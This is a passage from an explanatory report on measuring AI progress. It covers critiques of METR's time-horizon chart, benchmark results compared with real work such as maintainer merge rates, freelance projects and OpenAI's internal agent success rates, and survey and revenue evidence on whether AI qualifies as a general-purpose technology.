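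On the three benchmarks where progress sped up, two straight lines predicted results best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as steeply. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test shows that progress sped up but not how fast it is going. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect. WeirdML is still the better guide to whether there is a plateau, because developers have paid it less attention, and its scores kept rising at a constant rate.

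### Unrealistic tasks and few human testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin doubts that the time horizon measures much of substance. He argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own paper, which lists ways they are easier than real work. The tasks involve no other agents, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. When METR sorted its tasks by "messiness", no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

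METR concedes most of the point. It says its human times describe someone with little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and that an employee who knows the project would be faster. It also says agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. It therefore rejects the inference that an 8-hour horizon would let AI automate every job. The messiness result needs updating because it covers models only up to early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour.

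Witkin also criticizes how METR measured human completion times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional networks and used 286 successful attempts for 97 of the tasks, or about three per task. It also paid by the hour, which rewards slowness, though its bonuses reward speed. By the rules Witkin describes, a tester paid $100 an hour for a task that takes 4 hours on average would earn $900 for finishing fastest in 3 hours and $800 for finishing in 6. But a tester with no chance of being fastest still gains $100 from each extra hour.

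If the testers were so slow that every time is double what it should be, every horizon would be double too, but the doubling time would be the same, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. The trend is wrong only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. That could well have happened with the longest tasks, where METR relied on estimates for 26 of 31. Witkin's argument is therefore a strong objection to any specific figure for a model's horizon, but a weaker objection to the claim that horizons are growing fast.

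His third criticism could affect the trend directly. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks, have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. If newer models have seen more of them, some of the measured growth comes from memorization. The 73 tasks that METR added in January also came from HCAST. Memorization can't explain proofs of open mathematical problems, but it may have contributed to the software trend, so the new tasks from November deserve more weight.

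### The 50 per cent threshold

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, some observers concluded that the model had exceeded what the chart could measure. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50 per cent success rate, which is a low standard for anyone who needs dependable work. At 80 or 95 per cent, the same tasks still left plenty of room to measure improvement. He also pointed out that the chart covers only software.

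In the worked example above, where each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours has a 99 per cent horizon of 8 hours ÷ 99, or about five minutes. Marcus is therefore right that the choice of threshold makes an enormous difference. But the ratio between the two horizons stays constant as long as the curve keeps its slope. A factor of 99 is 6.6 doublings, which take about two years at 3.6 months each. On those assumptions, the 99 per cent horizon would reach 8 hours about two years after the 50 per cent horizon did.

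METR says that the time-horizon trends at 50 and 80 per cent success are very similar, and it expects the same at higher levels. But Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 per cent while its 80 per cent horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as those of older models. A few months later, Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at 80 per cent, according to Naam. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few faulty ones would make the estimate unreliable. If the scoring program rejects correct answers on two tasks in a hundred, even a perfect model cannot reach 99 per cent.

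A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50 per cent horizon and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks it consistently completes could rely on it for those.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons grew exponentially in science and mathematics, as they did in software. They ranged from 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Marcus can still object that answers in these fields are checkable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

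### Whether the line is built into the method

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling of METR's time horizons follows almost automatically from the logistic fit. Once METR assumes that curve, a new model that solves one more hard task will land near the trend line, and METR mostly adds models it expects to extend the record. The post recovers the horizons from the models' overall accuracy alone.

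The objection is right that the curve turns small gains in accuracy into large multiples of time. METR's first suite had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, so two or three successes could add hours to a model's horizon. But the curve does not create the gains in accuracy. If new models had stopped solving additional tasks, their horizons would have stopped growing whatever curve METR chose.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a scale on which equal distances mean equal differences, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Without such a scale, we cannot say that AI is improving exponentially or that a new model was a small step. A rise from 0 to 1 per cent on a test of making scientific breakthroughs could transform the world, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent on another test could change nothing. Lewis accepts that scores usually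 rank models correctly, but they cannot show how much better one model is than another.

Time horizons in hours measure the length of the task rather than the model's capability. On the logarithmic axis of METR's chart, going from a 1-minute horizon to a 2-minute one counts as the same improvement as going from 20 hours to 40, which is an unproven convention. Epoch AI's finding of acceleration depends on the same kind of choice.

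METR has tried money as an alternative measure. Its "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes, is the budget at which spending on an AI agent or a human expert would buy the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested the measure on the speed contest for training a small language model, where it estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. A dollar means the same at every point on the scale, which answers part of Lewis's complaint, but each result applies to only one problem.

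### Whether the scores have flattened

Lewis's argument weakens claims about acceleration much more than it weakens the case against a plateau, because the ranking of models is enough to show that new ones still beat old ones, and they do. The noise could hide a pause of several months, since the interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers about a year of progress at the current rate. It could not hide a longer pause, since a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 is five times the top of GPT-5's interval from August 2025. Scores are also rising on messier work than METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Individual benchmarks have flattened only where models were already getting nearly every question right. Overall, scores have not flattened on tasks that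 can be checked automatically, and there are too few measurements to say whether they have on tasks that need judgment.

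## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Most benchmark tasks can be scored by a program, so rising scores matter to an employer only as far as the employer's work resembles those tasks. METR concedes that its own suite differs from real work, and Lee adds that the goals of office work shift along the way and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. An agent that fails one test task by deleting the wrong file might lose a company a week of orders by making the same mistake at work.

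Test scores also leave out the time people spend checking. Suppose an employee needs T hours for a task, an agent gets it right with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the employee has to redo every failed task from scratch, the agent saves time on average only when

c < p × T

If an agent succeeds half the time on a task that takes a person 4 hours, using it saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than 2 hours. An agent that succeeds only one time in ten is still worth using if checking takes less than 24 minutes. In mathematics, a proof checker brings checking time close to zero, but a legal opinion may take nearly as long to check as to write, so even a very good model would save little time.

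### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in open-source software projects. The model receives the project's code, writes a change, and succeeds if the change passes a set of automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code also has to accept the change.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Because maintainers' decisions vary, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate therefore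 scores 50.

Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the benchmark score was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not fix the problem.

The models had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the faults and does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. But it was lenient in telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since a project would normally require tests.

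Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that led the field on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The acceptance rate also doesn't reflect all progress. It hardly moved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

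### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators instead of automatic scoring. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale Labs, the research arm of the company Scale AI, built it from work that freelancers had already done, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and jewellery designs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects, which took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

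The highest score as of July 2026 was 15.8 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5:

| Agent | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch (Manus) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

(The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 16.1 per cent, which would be 37 of the 230 projects that Scale Labs keeps private.)

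Better models account for only part of this sixfold rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer agents also had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $30 for the agents at launch. If it spent the full $150 on every attempt and succeeded 15.8 per cent of the time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with the $633 that the average freelancer charged. A client who knew which kinds of project the agent handles well would pay much less per success. Without that knowledge, someone has to check the 240 results to find the 38 acceptable ones.

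Automatic checking does not yet solve that problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it agreed with people on the average success rate of older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 per cent, more than twice what human evaluators gave them. One of GPT-5.5's projects, a 3D bathroom design with realistic pictures of the result, shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the design file to notice this, and agents still operate such software badly. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could be somewhat useful for tracking progress.

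Agents succeeded about as often on the long projects as on the short ones, and the Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't fit this kind of work. Agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but in a few minutes they can finish some coding and digital art that takes people hours. METR's working-week figure for software therefore doesn't apply to freelance work in general.

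Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this index and two similar ones to go along with practical usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do a whole profession's work.

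### Progress per dollar

An agent also has to be worth its cost, which METR's expenditure horizon measures. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, the best agents were better value than people only up to budgets of two or three thousand dollars.

To work out what people achieve per dollar, METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Speeding up training by 1 per cent took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost stayed nearly constant as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so doubling the budget roughly doubles the gain. For the newest agents, each doubling of the budget instead adds about the same amount as the last. They do well with small budgets but fall behind people at larger ones.

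The result depends heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks its $2,500 estimate of the human cost is probably too low, because it leaves out the research papers that some contributors drew on and much of the time they spent thinking. A higher human cost would make the agents look better. But METR ignored whether the contest's maintainer would have accepted the agents' changes. The maintainer estimated that about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's would be mergeable, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One exception was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of the training run.

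METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on this contest. People working with agents might do better than either alone, but METR did not test that. Its harness was also probably wasteful, with experiments accounting for 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' spending.

### What OpenAI's staff hand over

OpenAI's records are closer to ordinary work, because its staff give agents whatever they need done. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI excludes cases where the outcome is unclear. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at 4 to 8 hours.

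OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is important, because in its November update the company estimated that agents working alone succeeded on only 35 per cent of tasks of 4 to 8 hours in October, up from 13 per cent in March.

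The type of task matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35 per cent of requests to launch one and 25 per cent of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives OpenAI's success rates for answering technical questions (72 per cent) and building training environments (29 per cent). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

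### Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind published a chart like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses both companies' charts to estimate the longest task that staff can hand over with an 80 per cent chance of success. He puts it at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the agents' tools, but does not describe adjusting Google's, so the two are not strictly comparable.

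Naam then used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the time horizons that benchmarks would predict. The predictions were about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

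Part of the gap comes from whose time METR and OpenAI measure. METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to them, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's time estimates are for its own experienced staff, it might estimate less than one hour for a task that METR would rate at 8 hours. Dividing by ten would reduce Naam's gaps to about 3 and 4, but ten is the upper end of the estimate.

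OpenAI's success rates can also misrepresent the trend. The company reported in September that staff were handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the models improved. If tasks of a given length have also become harder, the success rates understate the models' progress. But staff also learn which requests fail and stop making them, which raises the rates. OpenAI warned in November that part of the improvement may come from such changes. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger. The AI classifier also casts doubt on the rates, because the Center for AI Safety's judge scored the newest models far too highly.

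The choice of an 80 per cent threshold matters as well. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's published rates gives a rough idea of how much, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
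| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate matches Naam's 16 minutes, partly by luck. It extends a curve far beyond the two points that define it, and it would have been 24 minutes if agents had succeeded on 33 per cent of the longer tasks instead of 35. The 50 per cent horizon is closer to the data. It grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's latest suite. At 2.2 hours, it is about an eighteenth of the working week METR estimates for GPT-6 Astra, and differences in expertise could explain more than half of that gap.

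Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as the length of task a company can safely delegate. His evidence that real-world progress is much slower is weaker, because it depends mainly on the 80 per cent horizon, which is harder to estimate than the 50 per cent horizon.

### Signs of a plateau in usefulness

Recent data mostly rule out a plateau in AI's usefulness, in which each new model would score higher on benchmarks but people would accept no more of its work. Success on the Remote Labor Index doubled between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and OpenAI's agents finished far more of the longer tasks in October than in March. The data on code changes end in 2025, so they can't settle whether usefulness has plateaued.

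The exception is the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI, which may have barely moved. One explanation is that the models have become more capable but not much more reliable, which would matter to any business that can't check everything. Another is that some requests fail whatever the model does. If 15 per cent of requests were too vague to carry out, an agent would need to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, and a much better model might still reach that level only on very short tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but it requires a guess at how common they are.

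Growing use of the agents is another sign. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August, at the prices the company charges customers, and $2,400 worth in October. To keep the agents for three months, the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. These people work for the company that sells the agents and don't pay for what they use, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence than a client's decision to accept finished work. Still, the results suggest that the agents were becoming more useful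 to them.

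## Whether AI meets the tests for a general-purpose technology

Whether a technology is general-purpose depends on how well it works, who uses it, and what they build with it. Economists base their tests on a theory Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995).

### Why both sides invent too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg divide an economy into a core technology and the sectors that apply it. In their model, inventions in the core technology raise the return to inventions in those sectors, and vice versa. Electric motors, for example, are a core technology used by textile mills and car plants. A better motor gives a mill more reason to redesign its looms. Each mill that does so enlarges the market for motors, which gives their makers more reason to improve them.

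Neither side collects all the value it creates, though. Suppose a better motor costs $10 million to develop, and three industries would each gain $8 million from it if they spent $3 million on new machines. The whole project costs $19 million and yields $24 million, so it is worth doing. Whether it happens depends on the price of the motor, which decides how much of the gain goes to its maker:

| Maker's share of the gain | Maker's income (cost $10m) | Each industry keeps (cost $3m) | What happens |
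|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | $8.0m | $5.3m | Nobody develops the motor |
| One-half | $12.0m | $4.0m | Both sides invest |
| Two-thirds | $16.0m | $2.7m | The industries keep their old machines |

Even with an equal split, if one industry holds back, the maker's income falls to $8 million and the other two industries also lose their better motor. No industry considers that harm to the others when it decides. In general, both sides invest less than would be best for the economy.

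This mechanism works only if the technology meets all three tests. Many sectors must use it, because a single buyer and seller could settle the problem with a contract. The core technology must keep improving, or the gains end once everyone has adopted it. The sectors that use it must also invent things of their own, or it is only a cheaper version of something they already bought.

The electric motor was widely adopted and improved for decades, and it also passed the third test. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey write in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that once each machine had its own motor instead of a belt from a central steam-driven shaft, engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work, which helped make Ford's assembly line possible.

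### Which tasks AI could speed up

The earliest evidence on wide use came from job descriptions. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, estimated how much of each American occupation was exposed to language models. (The first "GPTs" are OpenAI's models, and the second are general-purpose technologies.) For each task that the US Department of Labor lists under an occupation, people and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering the quality. They sorted the tasks into those a chatbot alone could speed up that much, those that would also need extra software, and those where even that would not be enough.

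If a chatbot could speed up two of a job's ten equally important tasks, and a chatbot with extra software could speed up another four, the job's exposure is 20 per cent with the chatbot alone and 60 per cent with the software. A middle measure gives the four tasks that need the software half weight, which makes 40 per cent. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19 per cent had jobs in which at least half were.

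These are judgments about what a model could do, not whether anybody will use it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues warn in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that the estimates also depend heavily on the assumptions behind them.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, checked the predictions against real use. They analysed 200,000 conversations from 2024 between Americans and Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, and had a language model match each one to the Department of Labor's list of 332 work activities. An activity adds to an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of the chatbot's use. Its contribution is its weight in the job, multiplied by how often Copilot completed such tasks and by how often Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. So an activity with a weight of 30 per cent, a completion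 rate of 80 per cent and a breadth of 50 per cent adds

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12

The scores largely agreed with the predictions of Eloundou and colleagues (a correlation of 0.73). Most occupations had some overlap with what people used Copilot for, because most involve gathering, writing or explaining information. Use also became more varied, with three-quarters of what users wanted covered by 20 kinds of goal in the first month and 28 by the ninth. The level of the scores depends on the 0.05 per cent cut-off, so they are better for ranking occupations than for estimating how much of the economy AI can reach.

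### How many firms and workers use it

The US Census Bureau surveys firms about AI every two weeks, sending each round to 200,000 businesses. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", which leaves out a company that uses it only for emails or bookkeeping. It now asks about use in any business function. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reports that 7 per cent of US firms answer yes to the narrow question and 17 per cent to the broad one.

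On the broad question, AI use rose from 17.3 per cent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 per cent on 1 November 2026, according to figures collected in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. If use kept rising by about 8 percentage points a year, it would reach half of all firms in about three years.

The Census Bureau changed its wording again in October, this time because of an executive order. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the survey now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share of firms reporting use was 24.6 per cent just before the change and 24.2 per cent just after, so the new name seems to have confused few respondents.

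The same survey showed a dip in AI use by large firms in 2025, but it did not begin a lasting decline. In September 2025 Apollo, an investment firm, published a chart showing that use by firms with 250 or more employees had fallen from about 14 to 12 per cent, and large companies seemed to be giving up on AI. In Willison's updated chart, the share of such firms using AI in any function rose from about 30 per cent in early 2026 to 41 per cent in October. Because the survey's question changed, the data don't show what happened in between.

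Firms have also predicted their own use fairly well. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that just over 20 per cent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and 21.7 per cent were using it at the end of June.

Surveys of workers give higher figures. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 per cent of Americans had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, by late 2024. The survey they work with, the Real-Time Population Survey, put use for work alone at about 41 per cent in November 2025, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, questioned nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and Baily and colleagues collect results from McKinsey, Gallup and the Pew Research Center:

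| Survey | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms using AI in any function | November 2026 | 25% |
| Pew | US workers using AI for at least some of their work | September 2025 | 21% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Americans using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Gallup | US workers who have used AI at work | Late 2025 | 50% |
| Gallup | US workers who use AI daily | Late 2025 | 13% |
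| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia using AI | Early 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey | Mostly large corporations using AI | November 2025 | 88% |

Much of the spread in estimates of AI adoption comes from whether firms are weighted by their number of employees. Most firms are tiny, and the Census Bureau's headline figure gives a five-person shop the same weight as a bank. If nine such shops use no AI and one firm with 105 employees does, then 10 per cent of firms use it, but 70 per cent of employees work for a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Bureau's own data for the winter of 2025–26 by employment, which raises the share from 18 to 32 per cent.

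Use is also uneven across the economy. In May, 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14 per cent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Baily and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of requests to Claude, in which programmers and scientists are far over-represented. Occupations with 87.6 per cent of American jobs account for no more than their proportional share of requests. AI therefore has users in every large sector but is nowhere near as universal as electricity, and whether that counts as "wide use" depends on the threshold chosen.

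### How heavily they use it

A firm counts as an AI user whether it has rebuilt its customer service around AI or has one manager who sometimes drafts a letter with it. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the executives in their study use AI regularly, but that average use is 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

Intensity of use is rising faster than the number of users. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. The number of tokens it produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among customers that already had the product in June. If the June level is 100, total use rose by about 600 and existing customers' use by almost 300, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. Tokens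 are an imperfect measure, since longer answers use more of them without necessarily being more helpful.

In these organisations, people in many jobs and at all levels use the product, and junior staff send many more messages than senior staff. The most common uses are writing, communication and summarising information, but people also use it for planning, data analysis, legal work and finance. Chatterji and colleagues consider this breadth consistent with a general-purpose technology for office work. They all work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors, and their data cover only organisations that chose to buy the product. Among US public companies, buyers are larger than non-buyers and spend more on research and administration.

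### What customers pay

Revenue is a useful check on surveys, because customers presumably value a service at least as much as they pay for it. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web. But Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. The company replied that it was "rapidly growing".

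Two months of flat revenue at one company are weak evidence that demand has levelled off. Customers may have moved to competitors. Revenue can also stay flat while use grows, as when a company halves its prices and its customers use twice as much. OpenAI's losses raise a more serious doubt. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Customers were willing to pay the current price, but nobody knows how many would pay one that covered all of OpenAI's costs, including the cost of developing its next models.

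### Whether the core keeps improving

Continued improvement is the test AI passes most clearly, since scores on checkable tasks were still rising in late 2026. Baily and colleagues add that the improvement must not come simply from using more inputs. A technology that improves only because developers spend more on it does much less for productivity. GPT-3 was far better than the first GPT model of 2018, but it also had about 1,500 times as many weights.

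Costs have fallen as well, however. Baily and colleagues compare two graphics chips, the kind of processor that AI runs on:

| Year | Price | Trillion operations per second | Price per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $349 | 0.3 | $1,163 |
| 2024 | $299 | 15.1 | $20 |

That is a fall of 98 per cent in 17 years. Better training methods and smaller models have further reduced the cost of a fixed level of ability. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a 280-fold drop.

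The prices of the best models have not fallen nearly this fast, because developers have put much of the saving into larger models and longer reasoning. But a hospital that needs a summary of a patient's notes doesn't need the most capable model, so the price of a fixed level of ability is more relevant to it.

### Further inventions

New products are the easiest inventions to list. Baily and colleagues begin with ChatGPT. People could already use OpenAI's models through a Python program or a test website, but ChatGPT added a chat window that anyone could use. Other examples are assistants built into code editors and office software, agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims, and software kits that connect AI models to robots. Most of these came from AI and software companies, but the theory is about inventions by the sectors that apply the technology.

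Patents are weaker evidence than they first appear. Baily and colleagues report that US patents related to AI began to climb in 2018 and have stayed about 50 per cent higher since 2019, so the rise came well before ChatGPT. AI patents also mostly cover improvements to AI itself, and do not include products designed with its help, such as a better brake or a new drug.

Software offers a more direct measure. Programmers import libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or running a website, and a programmer who starts using a new library is usually trying something new. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise Python code written by AI. They paired functions written by people with AI versions, which they made by having one language model describe each function and another write a new one from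 the description. They then applied the classifier to the public contributions of about 200,000 programmers up to the end of 2024, when AI wrote about 30 per cent of new Python functions in the United States.

When Daniotti and colleagues compared the same programmers at different times, they associated that level of AI use with 2.2 per cent more new libraries and 3.5 per cent more new combinations of libraries. The programmers also contributed 2.4 per cent more code changes overall, so the rise in new libraries may just reflect more programming, though the rise in combinations is harder to explain that way. The researchers say their design is not ideal for proving cause and effect, and their data end before coding agents became common.

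### The inventions that users have to make

Bresnahan, one of the theory's two founders, doubts in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024) that AI is a general-purpose technology yet. He observes that its early commercial uses were narrow but extremely profitable, and that comparable uses throughout the economy would cause a growth boom. But he argues that spreading such uses that widely will require further innovation.

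The missing step is what economists call co-invention, in which a firm invents a new way to use a technology it did not create in its own business. An IMF (2025) article notes that this meant bringing workers into factories for steam power and redesigning production lines for electricity. Co-invention depends on knowledge of the firm's own customers, data and procedures, so the AI company cannot do it for the firm. Bresnahan found that companies had adopted earlier forms of AI mainly where little co-invention was necessary, above all in businesses that had been digital from the start.

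Castellacci describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG recently bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it the records of KPMG's past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documents. The assistant could then identify which conversions were safe and which customisations tended to break. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant but not the archive. KPMG trained no model of its own, and most of the work was choosing which of three million documents to include.

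Nobody knows how common such cases are. Of 44 recent studies of AI in firms that Castellacci reviewed, only four record what the firms use AI for. On balance, the available data fit Bresnahan's doubt, since the information sector leads in adoption and ChatGPT Enterprise buyers tend to be large firms that already invest heavily in research. Chatbots reduce the need for co-invention in simple uses, because a clerk can ask one to draft a letter without anyone redesigning the office. But the largest gains from earlier technologies came from that kind of redesign.

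### Inventing new ways to invent

AI might also speed up growth as an "invention in the method of inventing", which lowers the cost of research. Brookings' *Generative AI at the crossroads*, an earlier version of the work by Baily and colleagues, uses the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope to separate three types of technology. The light bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, and then the effect faded. The dynamo was a general-purpose technology. The microscope had few uses outside research, but it made later discoveries easier.

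Baily and colleagues find possible uses for generative AI at each stage of research. It can fill in gaps in imperfect observations, such as a telescope image distorted by the lens. It can analyse large bodies of text and draft literature reviews and grant applications, although Baily and colleagues leave open whether drafting saves time once someone has checked the result. Researchers can also test ideas on a "digital twin", a computer model of a patient or a factory, and so need fewer facilities.

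Baily and colleagues offer thin evidence that this has happened. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors, but this measures what companies talk about more than what they discover. The researchers also wonder whether a model trained on text can uncover fundamental laws or only apply rules of thumb. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are much stronger evidence than the company mentions because they are research results. The question that Baily and colleagues raise is still open in fields where results can't be checked automatically.

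### The verdicts

An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, concludes that generative AI appears to have all three defining characteristics of a general-purpose technology and "considerable potential to qualify" as one. Baily and colleagues reach a similar view. They call the evidence "suggestive" in their summary. In their conclusion they call it "strong", but there they mean the evidence for AI's potential to be both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of inventing. They expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity but think the range of plausible outcomes is wide.

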